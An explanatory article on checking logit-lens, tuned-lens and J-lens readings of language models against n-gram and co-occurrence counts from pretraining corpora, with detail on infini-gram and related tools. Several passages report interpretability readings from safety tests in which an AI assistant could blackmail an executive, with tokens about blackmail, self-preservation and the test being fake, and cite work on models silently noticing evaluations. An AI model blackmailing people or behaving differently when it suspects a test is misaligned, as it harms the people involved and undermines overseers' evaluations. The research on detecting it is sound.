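# Checking logit-lens readings against pretraining-corpus counts

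## What a vocabulary readout is and what a corpus baseline tests

A vocabulary readout turns one of a language model's internal states into a ranked list of words. Researchers read the list as a sign of what the model is computing before it produces any output. The simplest readout is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). A recent one is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues there used it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to look for reasoning steps that a model never writes down.

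Word frequency can also explain many of these lists. A word can rank high because it is common in the model's training text, or because it is common near the words of the prompt. Anyone with a searchable copy of that text can count how often each occurs. A corpus baseline is the set of token scores that such counts alone would predict for a given context. Comparing a lens reading with this baseline shows how much of the reading the counts account for.

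### From hidden states to token scores

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the model in nostalgebraist's post, has 50,257 of them. For every token position the model holds a vector, and a stack of layers changes that vector step by step. In the version of GPT-2 behind the post's main examples, the vector has 1,600 numbers and the stack has 48 layers. A hidden state is the vector for one token position after a given layer. Each layer adds to the hidden state and does not replace it:

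$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $F_\ell$ is the contribution of layer $\ell$. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (its final normalisation, written "norm" below). It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token, to get one score per token. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, which are the model's prediction of the next token.

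Nothing prevents a researcher from feeding an earlier hidden state into that same last step, and the logit lens consists of exactly this:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens sets to zero everything the later layers add to $h_\ell$, although the model's real scores include it. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why the method still produces readable words: layers that only add have little reason to change coordinates, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over one big one. The method yields little on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT 125M, for which Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers the top token was often just the input token.

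Their repair, the tuned lens, puts an affine map (a matrix and a constant vector) in front of the logit lens, one for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

They leave the model itself alone and train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,\text{softmax}(\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell))\big)\right]$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's own final prediction and $D_{KL}$, the KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. So the tuned lens gives the best guess at the model's eventual output that an affine map can extract from an early hidden state.

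The J-lens also multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, but the matrix is a derivative and involves no fitting to the output. Nudge a hidden state slightly and the nudge travels through the remaining layers, where it shifts the final-layer states at the same position and at every later one. For small nudges the relation is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average that matrix over positions and over a thousand 128-token sequences of text that resembles pretraining data:

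$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \qquad \text{JLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this readout reduces to the logit lens. Because $t' \ge t$, the average covers effects on later words as well as the next one. Gurnee and colleagues therefore read the top of the list as words that the hidden state disposes the model to say at some point, averaged over contexts. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) give a simpler description of the ranking, in which each token has one fixed direction per layer and its rank depends only on the inner product of that direction with the hidden state.

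### One prompt under three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues ran all three lenses on a multi-hop prompt, one whose answer depends on an unstated fact. They number layers from 0 to 100 as percentages of the model's depth. The J-lens gave "color" in its earlier readable layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the same upper layers as the J-lens, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" ranked lower.

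Gurnee and colleagues conclude from a sequence like "color, Mars, red" that the model worked out an intermediate step and then used it. They draw more serious conclusions from safety tests. In one test, an AI assistant finds material it could use to blackmail an executive. The words "fake" and "fictional" rose in the J-lens lists, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model had recognised the scenario as artificial.

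The conclusion in nostalgebraist's post was more modest. GPT-2's early layers gave nonsense or "shallow guesses" of roughly the right part of speech, and later layers gave better guesses. After "model with 175", for instance, the lens gave "million" at some layers and then a comma at later ones. The true next word was "billion".

Many people would write "million" after "175" without reading the rest of the sentence, and "Mars" and "red" often occur together in any large body of English.

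### How training text could produce the same list

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda uses the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to explain factual recall. Suppose a lens puts "basketball" near the top of its list at some position in this sentence.

A lens may rank a token highly just because the token is common. This is called the unigram explanation, since a unigram is a single token counted without context, and it threatens any claim that a reading concerns this prompt in particular. It is a poor explanation for "basketball" but a much better one for "the" or a comma. If an early hidden state carried nothing useful, training would push the tuned lens to use $b_\ell$ to return the average of the model's final predictions for every prompt. For a well-calibrated model, that average is close to plain token frequency.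 Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from $b_\ell$. Frequency may also raise tokens' ranks in the other lenses. Nanda suspects that more common tokens have somewhat longer rows in the unembedding matrix, which would put them in top-ten lists more often.

Or perhaps "basketball" is simply what usually comes after "Jordan plays the sport of". An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, and a table of n-gram counts would very probably rank "basketball" high here with no model involved. Continuation counts therefore cast doubt on the claim that a list shows retrieval or inference. They also cast doubt on gradual refinement, because a system that moved from single-token frequencies to longer and longer n-grams would also go from shallow guesses to better ones. In the original post, nostalgebraist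 considers a similar possibility, that an early hidden state might represent "plasma" only as the kind of word that follows "plasma". Early readings should then look like guesses made without context. nostalgebraist reports that they often did, but that they were just as often oddities like "Garland".

If the reading is taken earlier, at the token "Jordan", continuation counts would rank "basketball" low because it is an unlikely next word there. According to Nanda, the model looks up stored information about Jordan as soon as it processes the name, in case it is useful in a later sentence. But "Jordan" and "basketball" also often appear in the same documents and paragraphs, so a co-occurrence count, the number of documents or fixed-size windows that contain both terms, would rank "basketball" high at this position.

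Co-occurrence could explain the readings behind the more interesting claims that a model has inferred an unstated step, holds a concept in mind, or has noticed something about its situation. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, the J-lens list already held "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean" after the model had read only the word "shark". They take this, along with the animal words that fill the reading after a longer list of animals, as evidence that the model represents a shared category. A table of words found near "shark" might look much the same. In the blackmail scenario, "leverage" and "scandal" appeared while the model was processing emails about an executive's affair, and one would expect both words near such a story in any corpus. Nanda sees no great alternative explanation for the tokens about blackmail, self-preservation and fakery, but co-occurrence seems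 a decent one for "scandal". It seems weaker for "fake", though only a count could settle whether it explains that token.

Patchscopes, a related method, inserts a hidden state into a second prompt and has a model describe it in words. Gong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that familiar word associations can override the information in the inserted hidden state.

None of these explanations directly accounts for the results of interventions. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider", which is unsurprising because the prompt contains "webs". Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the "spider" direction in the hidden states for the "ant" direction, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps succeeded on 70% of two-hop prompts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The frequent appearance of "spider" near "webs" does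 not explain why the answer changed to the correct number for ants. Association is still hard to rule out, however. When Nanda and two co-workers repeated the multi-hop test on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping in the answer worked better than swapping in the intermediate step. Nanda attributes this to pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are linearly related. The corpus explanations are strongest when a researcher has only the list of words from the readout.

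### Matching the count to the lens

Researchers normally read the outputs of the logit lens and the tuned lens as guesses at the next token. The logit lens uses the model's own next-token prediction step, and the tuned lens is trained to match the model's next-token distribution, so continuation counts from the corpus are the natural baseline for both.

N-gram counts are too weak a baseline for the J-lens. Of the three lenses, it is the worst at predicting the model's next token, worse than the logit lens through most of the network, and Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a merit. A difference between a J-lens list and an n-gram table therefore shows very little. Co-occurrence counts are a closer comparison. Nanda points to the paper's comparison of variants, where a J-lens restricted to effects at the current position was only slightly better than the logit lens at recovering known intermediate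 concepts. The larger gain came from including later positions in the average, and co-occurrence counts over a window also pick up words that tend to appear somewhere in the text that follows.

It is less certain how long the counting window should be. The 128-token sequences set an upper limit on the distances that enter $J_\ell$. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) treats the J-lens mathematically as an expectation over future readouts and finds that it resolves into short-horizon predictions, which argues for counting within narrow windows rather than whole documents. In the last few layers, all three lenses converge on the model's next-token prediction, so continuation counts become the right comparison for the J-lens too.

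### Why a sensible-looking list is weak evidence

A J-lens user who reads the top ten tokens at 25 layers for each position of a 100-token prompt has 25,000 entries to scan. Some will seem apt whatever the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make sense of the top tokens at some positions and have not measured how common this is. A reader who remembers the apt lists and skips the rest will overrate the lens. Gurnee and colleagues chose their words for "recognises the test" from tokens that had reached the top 20 at some layer and position across six blackmail prompts. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but it does not show how many such words would turn up by association alone.

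Their controls rule out some explanations. To compare the lenses, they built six sets of prompts in which the intermediate concept appears neither in the input nor as the predicted output. This rules out simple echoing and next-token prediction, but the lens could still be showing a word that often appears near words in the input. In another experiment, the model copied a sentence about a painting while instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits, and "orange" was the top word in the readout midway through "crookedly". The target concepts almost never appeared without an instruction, so they did not come from the copied sentence. But the instruction contains the words "citrus fruits", and "orange" is surely among the words that most often appear near them.

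A corpus baseline replaces the intuition behind "surely" with a measured number. It can also provide a fairer comparison than an empty prompt. In one test, a question about the part of speech of the next word brought the correct answer, "adjective", into the J-lens list. "Noun" and "verb" also occur near the phrase "part of speech", so stronger evidence would be "adjective" ranking above them in this context and below them in others. Tokens like "noun" and "verb", which have about the same corpus statistics but no link to the hypothesis, are called matched control tokens.

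Scoring a lens against known behaviour can show that plausible readings are poor predictors. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports how well J-lens readings predicted whether a model would emit a particular marker, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The readout that the paper labels as Anthropic's had a median AUC of 0.531 over four benchmarks, while one based on an extended word list reached 0.717. Much of the difference came from the choice of words to look for. Even the extended list's scores ranged from 0.821 on one benchmark to 0.516 on another.

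A commenter on Nanda's review compared a J-lens with a word-counting baseline. The commenter used a released J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model was silently following a hint, and it scored 0.746 on held-out data. TF-IDF, a standard method that weights the words in a text by how rare they are across texts, scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. Without the baseline, 0.746 would have looked like a success. However, this was one person's experiment on one model, and the baseline counted words in the test transcripts, not in a pretraining corpus.

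## Choosing a model, a corpus and a search index

A corpus baseline needs counts from the text the model was trained on. For most of the readings in the previous section, only the developer can make these counts. Anthropic and Alibaba have not released the training text for Claude and Qwen, and Liu, Min and colleagues note in *Infini-gram* (2024) that GPT-2's is not public either. A researcher who wants a baseline therefore has to run the lens on one of the few models whose developers have published the training text.

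The logit lens and the J-lens are both easy to apply to a model with open data, since they need little beyond the model's weights. But most such models are small, and one with 7 or 13 billion parameters may never detect that a blackmail scenario is staged, which would leave less to study. A baseline on an open model can show what a lens tends to pick up, but it cannot determine the source of a particular reading from Claude.

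### Models with a searchable training corpus

Much of this work depends on infini-gram, a search engine that Liu and colleagues built to count phrases of any length in trillions of tokens. infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page lists the corpora that anyone can query over the internet. Several of them are the training text of an open model:

| Models | Training text | Size of the infini-gram index |
|---|---|---|
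| Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-Neo | the Pile | 383 billion tokens |
| OLMo 7B (April 2024) and 1B (July 2024) | Dolma v1.7 | 2.6 trillion |
| OLMo-2 | OLMo-mix-1124, then smaller late-stage mixes | 4.58 trillion, or 4.61 trillion with the late stages |
| Olmo 3 | Dolma 3 | none listed |

The Pile is an 800 GB collection of web pages, books, scientific papers, code and other text. The index matches only the standard Pythia models, because the other versions were trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile. The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also have open training text. For OLMo 2, Ai2 offers the data from every training stage, including the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant.

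The corpus version also has to match the one the model was trained on. According to infini-gram's *Changelog*, the service added an index of Dolma v1.7 in June 2024 and announced that the v1.6 index would be retired in July. Only a sample of v1.6, about 9 billion tokens, is still listed. The v1.7 index suits the two OLMo models in the table, but not a model trained on an earlier version of Dolma. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared these two models with counts from their training text.

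OLMo-2 presents a subtler problem because its developers trained it on OLMo-mix-1124 and then finished with a short annealing stage on a smaller, separate mix. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) used infini-gram to study how many copies of a sentence a model must see before they can be detected from its predictions. He searched only the OLMo-mix-1124 index, accepting that this would miss any copies in the annealing mix.

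That gap is now fairly easy to close because infini-gram also has indexes named after particular OLMo-2 chat models, and we can infer their contents from their token counts. infini-gram's *Python Package* page lists a separate index of 35.3 billion tokens for the 13B model's annealing and post-training data. That number plus the token count of OLMo-mix-1124 is exactly the token count of the 13B chat model's index. A researcher can query the online indexes for OLMo-mix-1124 and the 13B chat model, then subtract the first count from the second to get the number of occurrences in the annealing and post-training data.

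Late-stage text makes up less than 1% of the total, so it should hardly matter for ordinary words. It could matter for a phrase that occurs mainly in chat transcripts or exercises, and this text comes last in training. The late-stage index mixes annealing data with post-training data that the base model was not trained on. It also leaves out annealing documents that were already in the pretraining mix, so a document used in both stages counts only once.

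Olmo 3 and its training sets are the newest pair on the list and the least convenient, because infini-gram listed no index for any of the sets in June 2026. The European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue of how much of each model its makers release, links to a main mix of 5.5 trillion tokens, according to its name, and two later mixes of 100 billion each. Anyone can build an index with infini-gram's Python package, but at the usual 7 bytes per token, the main mix alone would fill about 38 TB of disk.

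### What a substitute corpus costs

With a closed model, the only option is to search another corpus and hope it resembles the real one. The best substitute is a corpus that follows a published recipe. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) paired Meta's LLaMA 65B with RedPajama, an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training data, and used co-occurrence counts to choose among five diagnoses in 719 medical exam questions. Choosing by RedPajama counts gave the right answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 47.0% for LLaMA 65B. With OLMo and its actual training corpus, accuracy was 46.7% for the counts and 44.1% for the model.

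The substitute performed about as well as the real corpus, but that result is an average over hundreds of questions about well-known diseases. A lens comparison may depend on a few counts, and those can differ widely between corpora. Nik Khah looked up 747 sentences from six novels in both OLMo-mix-1124 and the Pile, and the rank correlation between the two sets of counts was 0.15. In one sample, a typical sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in OLMo-mix-1124 and ten times in the Pile, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared five times in OLMo-mix-1124 and fourteen times in the Pile.

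Counts of sentences from novels differ especially widely between corpora, because they depend on how many copies of each book a corpus holds. Counts of "red", or of "France" and "Paris" appearing together, should agree much better across large English collections. The differences in sentence counts may affect a model's predictions less than you would expect from their size. Nik Khah ran the same sentences through an OLMo-2 model and a Pythia model of similar size, and compared sentences only within the same book. The model whose corpus held more copies predicted a sentence only very slightly better, with a rank correlation of −0.08 for the 7-billion-parameter pair.

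There is some evidence that the choice of corpus also matters for next-token predictions. Liu and colleagues mixed Pile counts into the predictions of several models and measured how much of the gap to perfect prediction this closed. It closed 34% of the gap for GPT-2 (1.6 billion parameters), which was not trained on the Pile, and 16% for GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), which was. Liu and colleagues suggest the difference in training data as the reason, but GPT-2 was also the worse predictor to begin with, which may explain some of the difference. If they are right, counts from a corpus the model wasn't trained on contain information missing from its training data, and a lens reading could differ from the baseline for that reason alone.

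When the model's pretraining corpus is closed, repeating the counts on two or three open corpora is an easy safeguard. If "basketball" outranks its matched control tokens near "Jordan" in Dolma, RedPajama and the Pile, it probably does so in the closed corpus too. If the order differs between the open corpora, their counts cannot support a conclusion about that token.

### How infini-gram counts a phrase

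The older way to count phrases is to make a table of every n-gram and how often it occurs. Liu and colleagues estimate that a table of all 5-grams in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would need 28 TB, and longer phrases would need far more. The infini-gram index instead stores the text itself, along with a sorted list of positions that makes any phrase quick to find.

To build an index, the software first turns the corpus into one long row of token numbers, the token array, with a special marker between documents. It then builds a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text, and the suffix array holds the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the string "aabaca", whose letters stand in for tokens. Counting positions from 0, its suffix array is the middle column here:

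| Rank | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | a |
| 1 | 0 | aabaca |
| 2 | 1 | abaca |
| 3 | 3 | aca |
| 4 | 2 | baca |
| 5 | 4 | ca |

The index stores only the positions, since the engine can read the suffixes from the token array. Every "a" in the string begins a suffix, and sorting puts these suffixes together at ranks 0 to 3. To count "a", the engine finds the first rank in this block, which is 0, and the first rank after it, which is 4. The difference, 4, is the number of times "a" occurs. For "ab", the block starts at rank 2 and the first rank after it is 3, so the count is 1.

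The engine finds each edge of a block by binary search. It takes the entry in the middle of the array, reads the text it points to, and compares that text with the query to decide which half contains the edge. Then it does the same in that half. Because every step halves the range, finding an edge among a trillion entries takes about 40 steps. An example in infini-gram's documentation searches for "natural language processing" in the Pile's validation set, a small part of the Pile that its makers held out. The block runs from rank 365,362,993 to just before rank 365,363,069, so the phrase occurs 76 times.

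The index uses 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token number and 5 for a position. The RedPajama index took about two days to build on one machine with 128 CPUs. The finished index stays on disk, and an average count on RedPajama takes less than 20 milliseconds. The length of the phrase makes almost no difference. On the Pile, Liu and colleagues measured 13 or 14 milliseconds for phrases of 2 to 1,000 tokens.

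The same sorting also puts all the continuations of a phrase such as "natural language" in one block, so infini-gram can return a distribution over next tokens. It can also find the longest ending of a prompt that occurs in the corpus, which the ∞-gram estimate in the next section requires.

These distributions are often estimated from samples. The public service uses at most 1,000 occurrences of the prompt. In an example from the documentation, "processing" follows "natural language" in 76 of 257 cases in the Pile's validation set, or 30%, but an estimate with the sample limit set to 10 gave 37%. A sample of 1,000 gives a much better estimate, but it will usually miss a token that follows the prompt once in 5,000 times. If such a token appears in a lens reading, it is better to query that token's probability after the prompt, which infini-gram computes by dividing two exact counts.

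### Counting words that occur near each other

For the J-lens, the more useful number is how often two terms occur close together. An AND query in infini-gram finds where each term occurs and counts the cases where the two are near enough to each other. Listing every occurrence of a common word takes too long, so above a certain frequency the engine checks a random sample and scales up the count.

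Jia and colleagues report that the terms can be at most 1,000 tokens apart, that the count becomes an estimate once either term occurs more than 500,000 times, and that at most four alternative spellings can be joined with OR. infini-gram's current documentation lists the first two figures as maximum settings. By default, the engine looks only 100 tokens away and starts sampling at 50,000 occurrences. The documentation lists no limit on OR terms, but a test query would show whether the server still has one.

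The settings can change a count greatly. In the Pile's validation set, "natural language processing" and "deep learning" occur together 6 times within 100 tokens and 14 times within 1,000. Sampling can distort a count even more. In the infini-gram documentation's example, "this" occurs near "that" exactly 480,107 times in the same text, but the default settings gave 982,128, about twice the true number, and sampling at 500,000 gave 430,527. Sampling can also return zero for pairs of simple words such as "birds" and "oil", according to the documentation. A published AND count is hard to interpret without its settings.

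Sampling will affect most of the pairs that matter for lens readings. Even "University of Washington" occurs 2.3 million times in RedPajama, so "red" and "Mars" are almost certainly above the sampling limit in any corpus of that size. The Python package has no fixed limit and can give exact counts on a local copy of the index. Amazon hosts the index files and charges about $0.09 per gigabyte to transfer them, which comes to roughly $250 for the Pile and over $3,000 for OLMo-2's main mix. The Pile's validation set is free and contains about a thousandth as much text as the full Pile, which is enough for common words.

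As for the window, the default of 100 tokens suits the J-lens, because it falls just inside the 128-token limit of the J-lens matrix.

*What's in My Big Data?* (WIMBD), a set of tools by Elazar and colleagues, uses the general-purpose search engine Elasticsearch to count the documents that contain a term, or both of two terms. Its indexes include Dolma and the Pile. Merullo and colleagues used it for GPT-J, but they point out that counting by whole documents gives slightly high counts. Training often splits a long document into several sequences of a fixed length. If "France" is in one sequence and "Paris" in another, the model never processes the two together, but WIMBD still counts the document.

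Merullo and colleagues wrote their own tool, Batch Search, to count terms in the sequences the model was trained on. Ai2 publishes what is needed to reconstruct OLMo's training batches in their original order. Batch Search goes through the sequences in these batches and records every appearance of each term on a list. Two terms co-occur if they appear in the same sequence. The researchers' search of about 2 trillion tokens of Dolma for some 10,000 names and other terms took 900 CPUs about a day.

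Because the batches are in order, you can also count terms up to any point in training. Merullo and colleagues did this for eight checkpoints (saved versions of the model), the earliest after 41 billion tokens and the last after 2 trillion. A lens reading from an early checkpoint can therefore have a baseline from only the text the model had seen by then, which an index of the finished corpus cannot provide. But counting a new term requires another pass through the data, whereas infini-gram answers a new query in milliseconds. GPT-J's exact batches are not available, so Merullo and colleagues used WIMBD instead for that model.

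The two tools could be compared directly for the final OLMo checkpoint, and their counts were very close. A line fitted to predict the Batch Search count from the WIMBD count had a slope of 0.94, so counting whole documents gave totals about 6% too high. That error is negligible for ranking facts by how often they occur. But document counts may still be a poor substitute for counts in a 100-token window, which is much narrower than a training sequence. In the example above, "deep learning" lost more than half its matches when the window shrank from 1,000 tokens to 100.

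### Errors in a count and how to spot them

An exact search misses any reprint with curly quotes, different punctuation or different line breaks, so Nik Khah treats a sentence's count as a minimum. Longer queries miss more. He took twelve passages from the middle of six novels and lengthened each query from 6 words to 40. Most counts held steady, but a few fell at least tenfold somewhere past 25 words, and one had reached zero by the tenth word. A full paragraph of 140 words typically returned nothing, although the books were certainly in the corpus. He settled on sentences of 10 to 16 words. A researcher who looks up a long lens prompt can run the same test, and a sudden drop in the count as the query grows suggests a difference in formatting.

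Short queries can instead overcount. A count of "Jordan" includes the country, and a count of "orange" includes the colour. infini-gram can return the matching passages, and reading a few dozen of them shows how often the unintended meaning appears. Counting pairs of terms is safer, since Merullo and colleagues cite earlier work which found that text containing both a fact's subject and its object usually expresses the fact.

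A server outage, a malformed query or a limit on the number of requests can produce an empty answer that looks like a count of zero. Nik Khah began every batch with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and saved nothing from the batch if that phrase had no matches. The same check would suit lens work, where the most striking result may be a word that the model ranks highly in a context where the corpus never has it. An AND query also needs a check that infini-gram has not marked the count as approximate, because sampling alone can produce a zero.

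Intuition about what is absent from a large corpus is also unreliable. Nik Khah changed one word in each of twelve famous lines, intending to create sentences that no one had written, but two of them were in the corpus.

The next source of error is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Nearly all of infini-gram's public indexes use the tokenizer of Llama 2, a later Meta model, and none of the models in the first table uses it. The same sample of Dolma comes to 9.2 billion tokens with the Llama 2 tokenizer and 8.0 billion with OLMo's. A lens list contains the model's own tokens, some of which may not exist in the index.

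infini-gram splits the query into Llama 2 tokens and counts that sequence, which is a nuisance for whole words and a worse problem for fragments. It finds only matches that line up with token boundaries, so a search for "a" counts the separate word "a" and not the letter. Searches for the logit-lens fragments "vah" and "valea" from the previous section would likewise count text where the fragment starts a word, although the model may use those tokens mostly in the middle of words.

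The clean solution is an index built with the model's own tokenizer. GPT-J uses the GPT-2 tokenizer, and infini-gram offers a free 2.2 GB index of the Pile's validation set built with it. For a larger corpus, the researcher has to build the index. infini-gram's *Indexing Custom Datasets* page explains how to do this with the GPT-2, Llama or OLMo tokenizer, or with one the user adds, but it limits the vocabulary to 65,535 tokens, and OLMo-2's has about 100,000. Tokengrams, which also uses suffix arrays, takes tokenized text and accepts the larger token IDs that such a vocabulary requires.

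infini-gram mini avoids tokens altogether. It searches the raw characters with an FM-index, a compressed relative of the suffix array that takes much less disk space and can reproduce the text it covers. The examples on infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* page include a recent web crawl and DCLM, the web collection that supplies about 95% of OLMo-2's main mix. A count there takes around half a second or more. Searching characters solves the problem with fragments but creates one with short words: a search for "red" also finds "hundred", unless the query includes the spaces around the word.

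Spaces and capitals split a word's count even when the tokenizers match. "Red", "red" and "red" with a space before it are usually three different tokens. To count a disease however it was written, Jia and colleagues generated the original, lower-case and capitalised forms of each term, with and without a leading space, and joined them with OR. Removing duplicates left most terms with four forms. Terms with more than four needed several queries, and for AND counts the researchers had to correct for overlaps between those queries to avoid counting a passage twice.

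Whether to merge the forms depends on the lens claim. If the claim is that the model represents the colour red, both the corpus counts and the lens scores need merging. If the claim is about the rank of one token, only that token's count is relevant. Merging only the counts or only the scores will make the lens and the corpus seem to disagree when they do not.

| Question | Tool | Main weakness |
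|---|---|---|
| How often does this phrase occur? | infini-gram | misses copies with different formatting |
| What comes after this phrase? | infini-gram | samples if the phrase occurs more than 1,000 times |
| How often are two terms within 100 tokens of each other? | infini-gram, AND query | rough estimates for common words |
| How many documents contain both terms? | WIMBD | includes pairs that the model never processed together |
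| How often had the model seen both terms by a given checkpoint? | Batch Search | needs the original training batches and a list of terms |
| How often does a string of characters occur, however a tokenizer cuts it? | infini-gram mini | slower, and finds short words inside longer ones |
| How often does one of the model's own tokens occur? | Tokengrams | the user has to build the index |

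## Computing which tokens the corpus alone would predict

To compare an index's counts with a lens's ranked list of tokens, a researcher first has to turn the counts into a score for each token. There are several ways to do this, and they can produce very different lists for the same prompt. In the formulas below, $v$ is a candidate token, $c$ is a word or phrase from the prompt, and $\text{cnt}(x)$ is the number of times $x$ occurs in a corpus of $N$ tokens.

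### Token frequency

The simplest score is the unigram probability, which ignores the prompt:

$$P(v) = \frac{\text{cnt}(v)}{N}$$

In the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) give the example of a word that occurs 400 times in a corpus of a million words, so its probability is 0.0004. infini-gram provides both a word's count and the size of the corpus, which it returns when the count query is empty.

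The resulting list is the same for every prompt, with function words and punctuation at the top, so it cannot explain why a lens shows different tokens for different prompts.

A word's count and the corpus total it is divided by should use the same unit. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared n-gram scores with the predictions of more than 1,400 model checkpoints. They counted whole words because the models had different tokenizers, but they divided by a total measured in tokens. Text contains more tokens than words, so their unigram scores may be slightly too low relative to those for longer n-grams. This doesn't affect a ranking by frequency alone, but it can matter when a baseline mixes unigrams with longer sequences. A lens study can avoid the problem by counting the model's own tokens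 throughout.

### Fixed-length contexts and backoff

An n-gram probability uses the previous $n-1$ tokens:

$$P_n(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1} \dots w_{i-1}) = \frac{\text{cnt}(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_i)}{\text{cnt}(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_{i-1})}$$

With $n = 2$, the prediction depends only on the previous token. In Jurafsky and Martin's data from a dialogue system for finding restaurants, "want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times, so the estimated probability of "to" after "want" is 0.66. Probabilities like this capture grammar and stock phrases well.

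N-gram tables also discard everything before the last few tokens. For example, given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and assuming one token per word, a 5-gram table uses only "plays the sport of". It ranks sports by how often they follow those four words, whoever is playing. If a lens shows "basketball" and the table ranks "football" higher, the lens hasn't necessarily revealed something that the corpus counts miss, because a 6-gram table, which would include "Jordan", might put "basketball" first.

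A larger $n$ would help, but longer sequences are rarer. Jurafsky and Martin chose eight words that go well together and counted all 64 ordered pairs in 9,332 restaurant queries. Half of the pairs never occurred. A pretraining corpus contains nearly every pair of common words, but it still lacks many sequences of six or seven words. If the context itself is missing, the formula divides by zero. In that case, infini-gram returns a probability of −1, which a script might sort along with the real scores if it doesn't filter it out.

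The usual solution is backoff. If a candidate never follows the full context, backoff drops the context's earliest token, repeating until the count is positive. Candidates may then get their scores from contexts of different lengths, so the scores no longer add up to 1. Katz backoff, an older method, corrects for this by discounting the counts.

Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, introduced a cheaper method for corpora of up to 2 trillion tokens and called it Stupid Backoff. It multiplies the score by a constant each time it shortens the context:

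$$S(w_i \mid w_{i-n+1} \dots w_{i-1}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{cnt}(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_i)}{\text{cnt}(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_{i-1})} & \text{if } \text{cnt}(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_i) > 0 \\[2ex] \alpha\, S(w_i \mid w_{i-n+2} \dots w_{i-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The usual value of $\alpha$ is 0.4, and the recursion ends with the unigram score. Michaelov and colleagues used this method with infini-gram counts, treating a word that never occurs as if it occurred once so that no score is zero.

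Suppose a four-token context occurs ten times and "golf" follows it once, so "golf" scores 0.1. If "tennis" never follows those four tokens but follows the last three of them 30% of the time, then with $\alpha = 0.4$ it scores 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and ranks above "golf". That seems reasonable when the longer context occurs only ten times, but $\alpha$ would be the same if it occurred ten thousand times.

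Stupid Backoff scores can rank tokens, but they are not probabilities. A researcher who needs probabilities can divide each score by the sum of the scores over the vocabulary. Brants and colleagues report that the method approaches the quality of the more elaborate Kneser-Ney smoothing as the amount of text grows.

### The longest match in the corpus

The ∞-gram of Liu and colleagues removes the need to choose $n$. It uses the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus:

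$$P_\infty(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1}) = \frac{\text{cnt}(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_i)}{\text{cnt}(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_{i-1})}$$

$$n = \max\{n' \in [1, i] : \text{cnt}(w_{i-n'+1} \dots w_{i-1}) > 0\}$$

This value of $n$, the effective n, is one more than the length of the matching ending. Ordinary backoff shortens the context whenever a candidate has no count. The ∞-gram shortens it only when the context itself has no match, so all candidates share the same context and their probabilities add up to 1. A token that never follows the matched text gets a probability of zero, however plausible it is.

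In Liu and colleagues' example, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" occurs 42 times in the indexed corpus, and the next token is always "Approach". The ∞-gram therefore gives "Approach" a probability of 1. If each word is one token and so is the comma, and this is the longest ending of the prompt found in the corpus, the effective n is 6.

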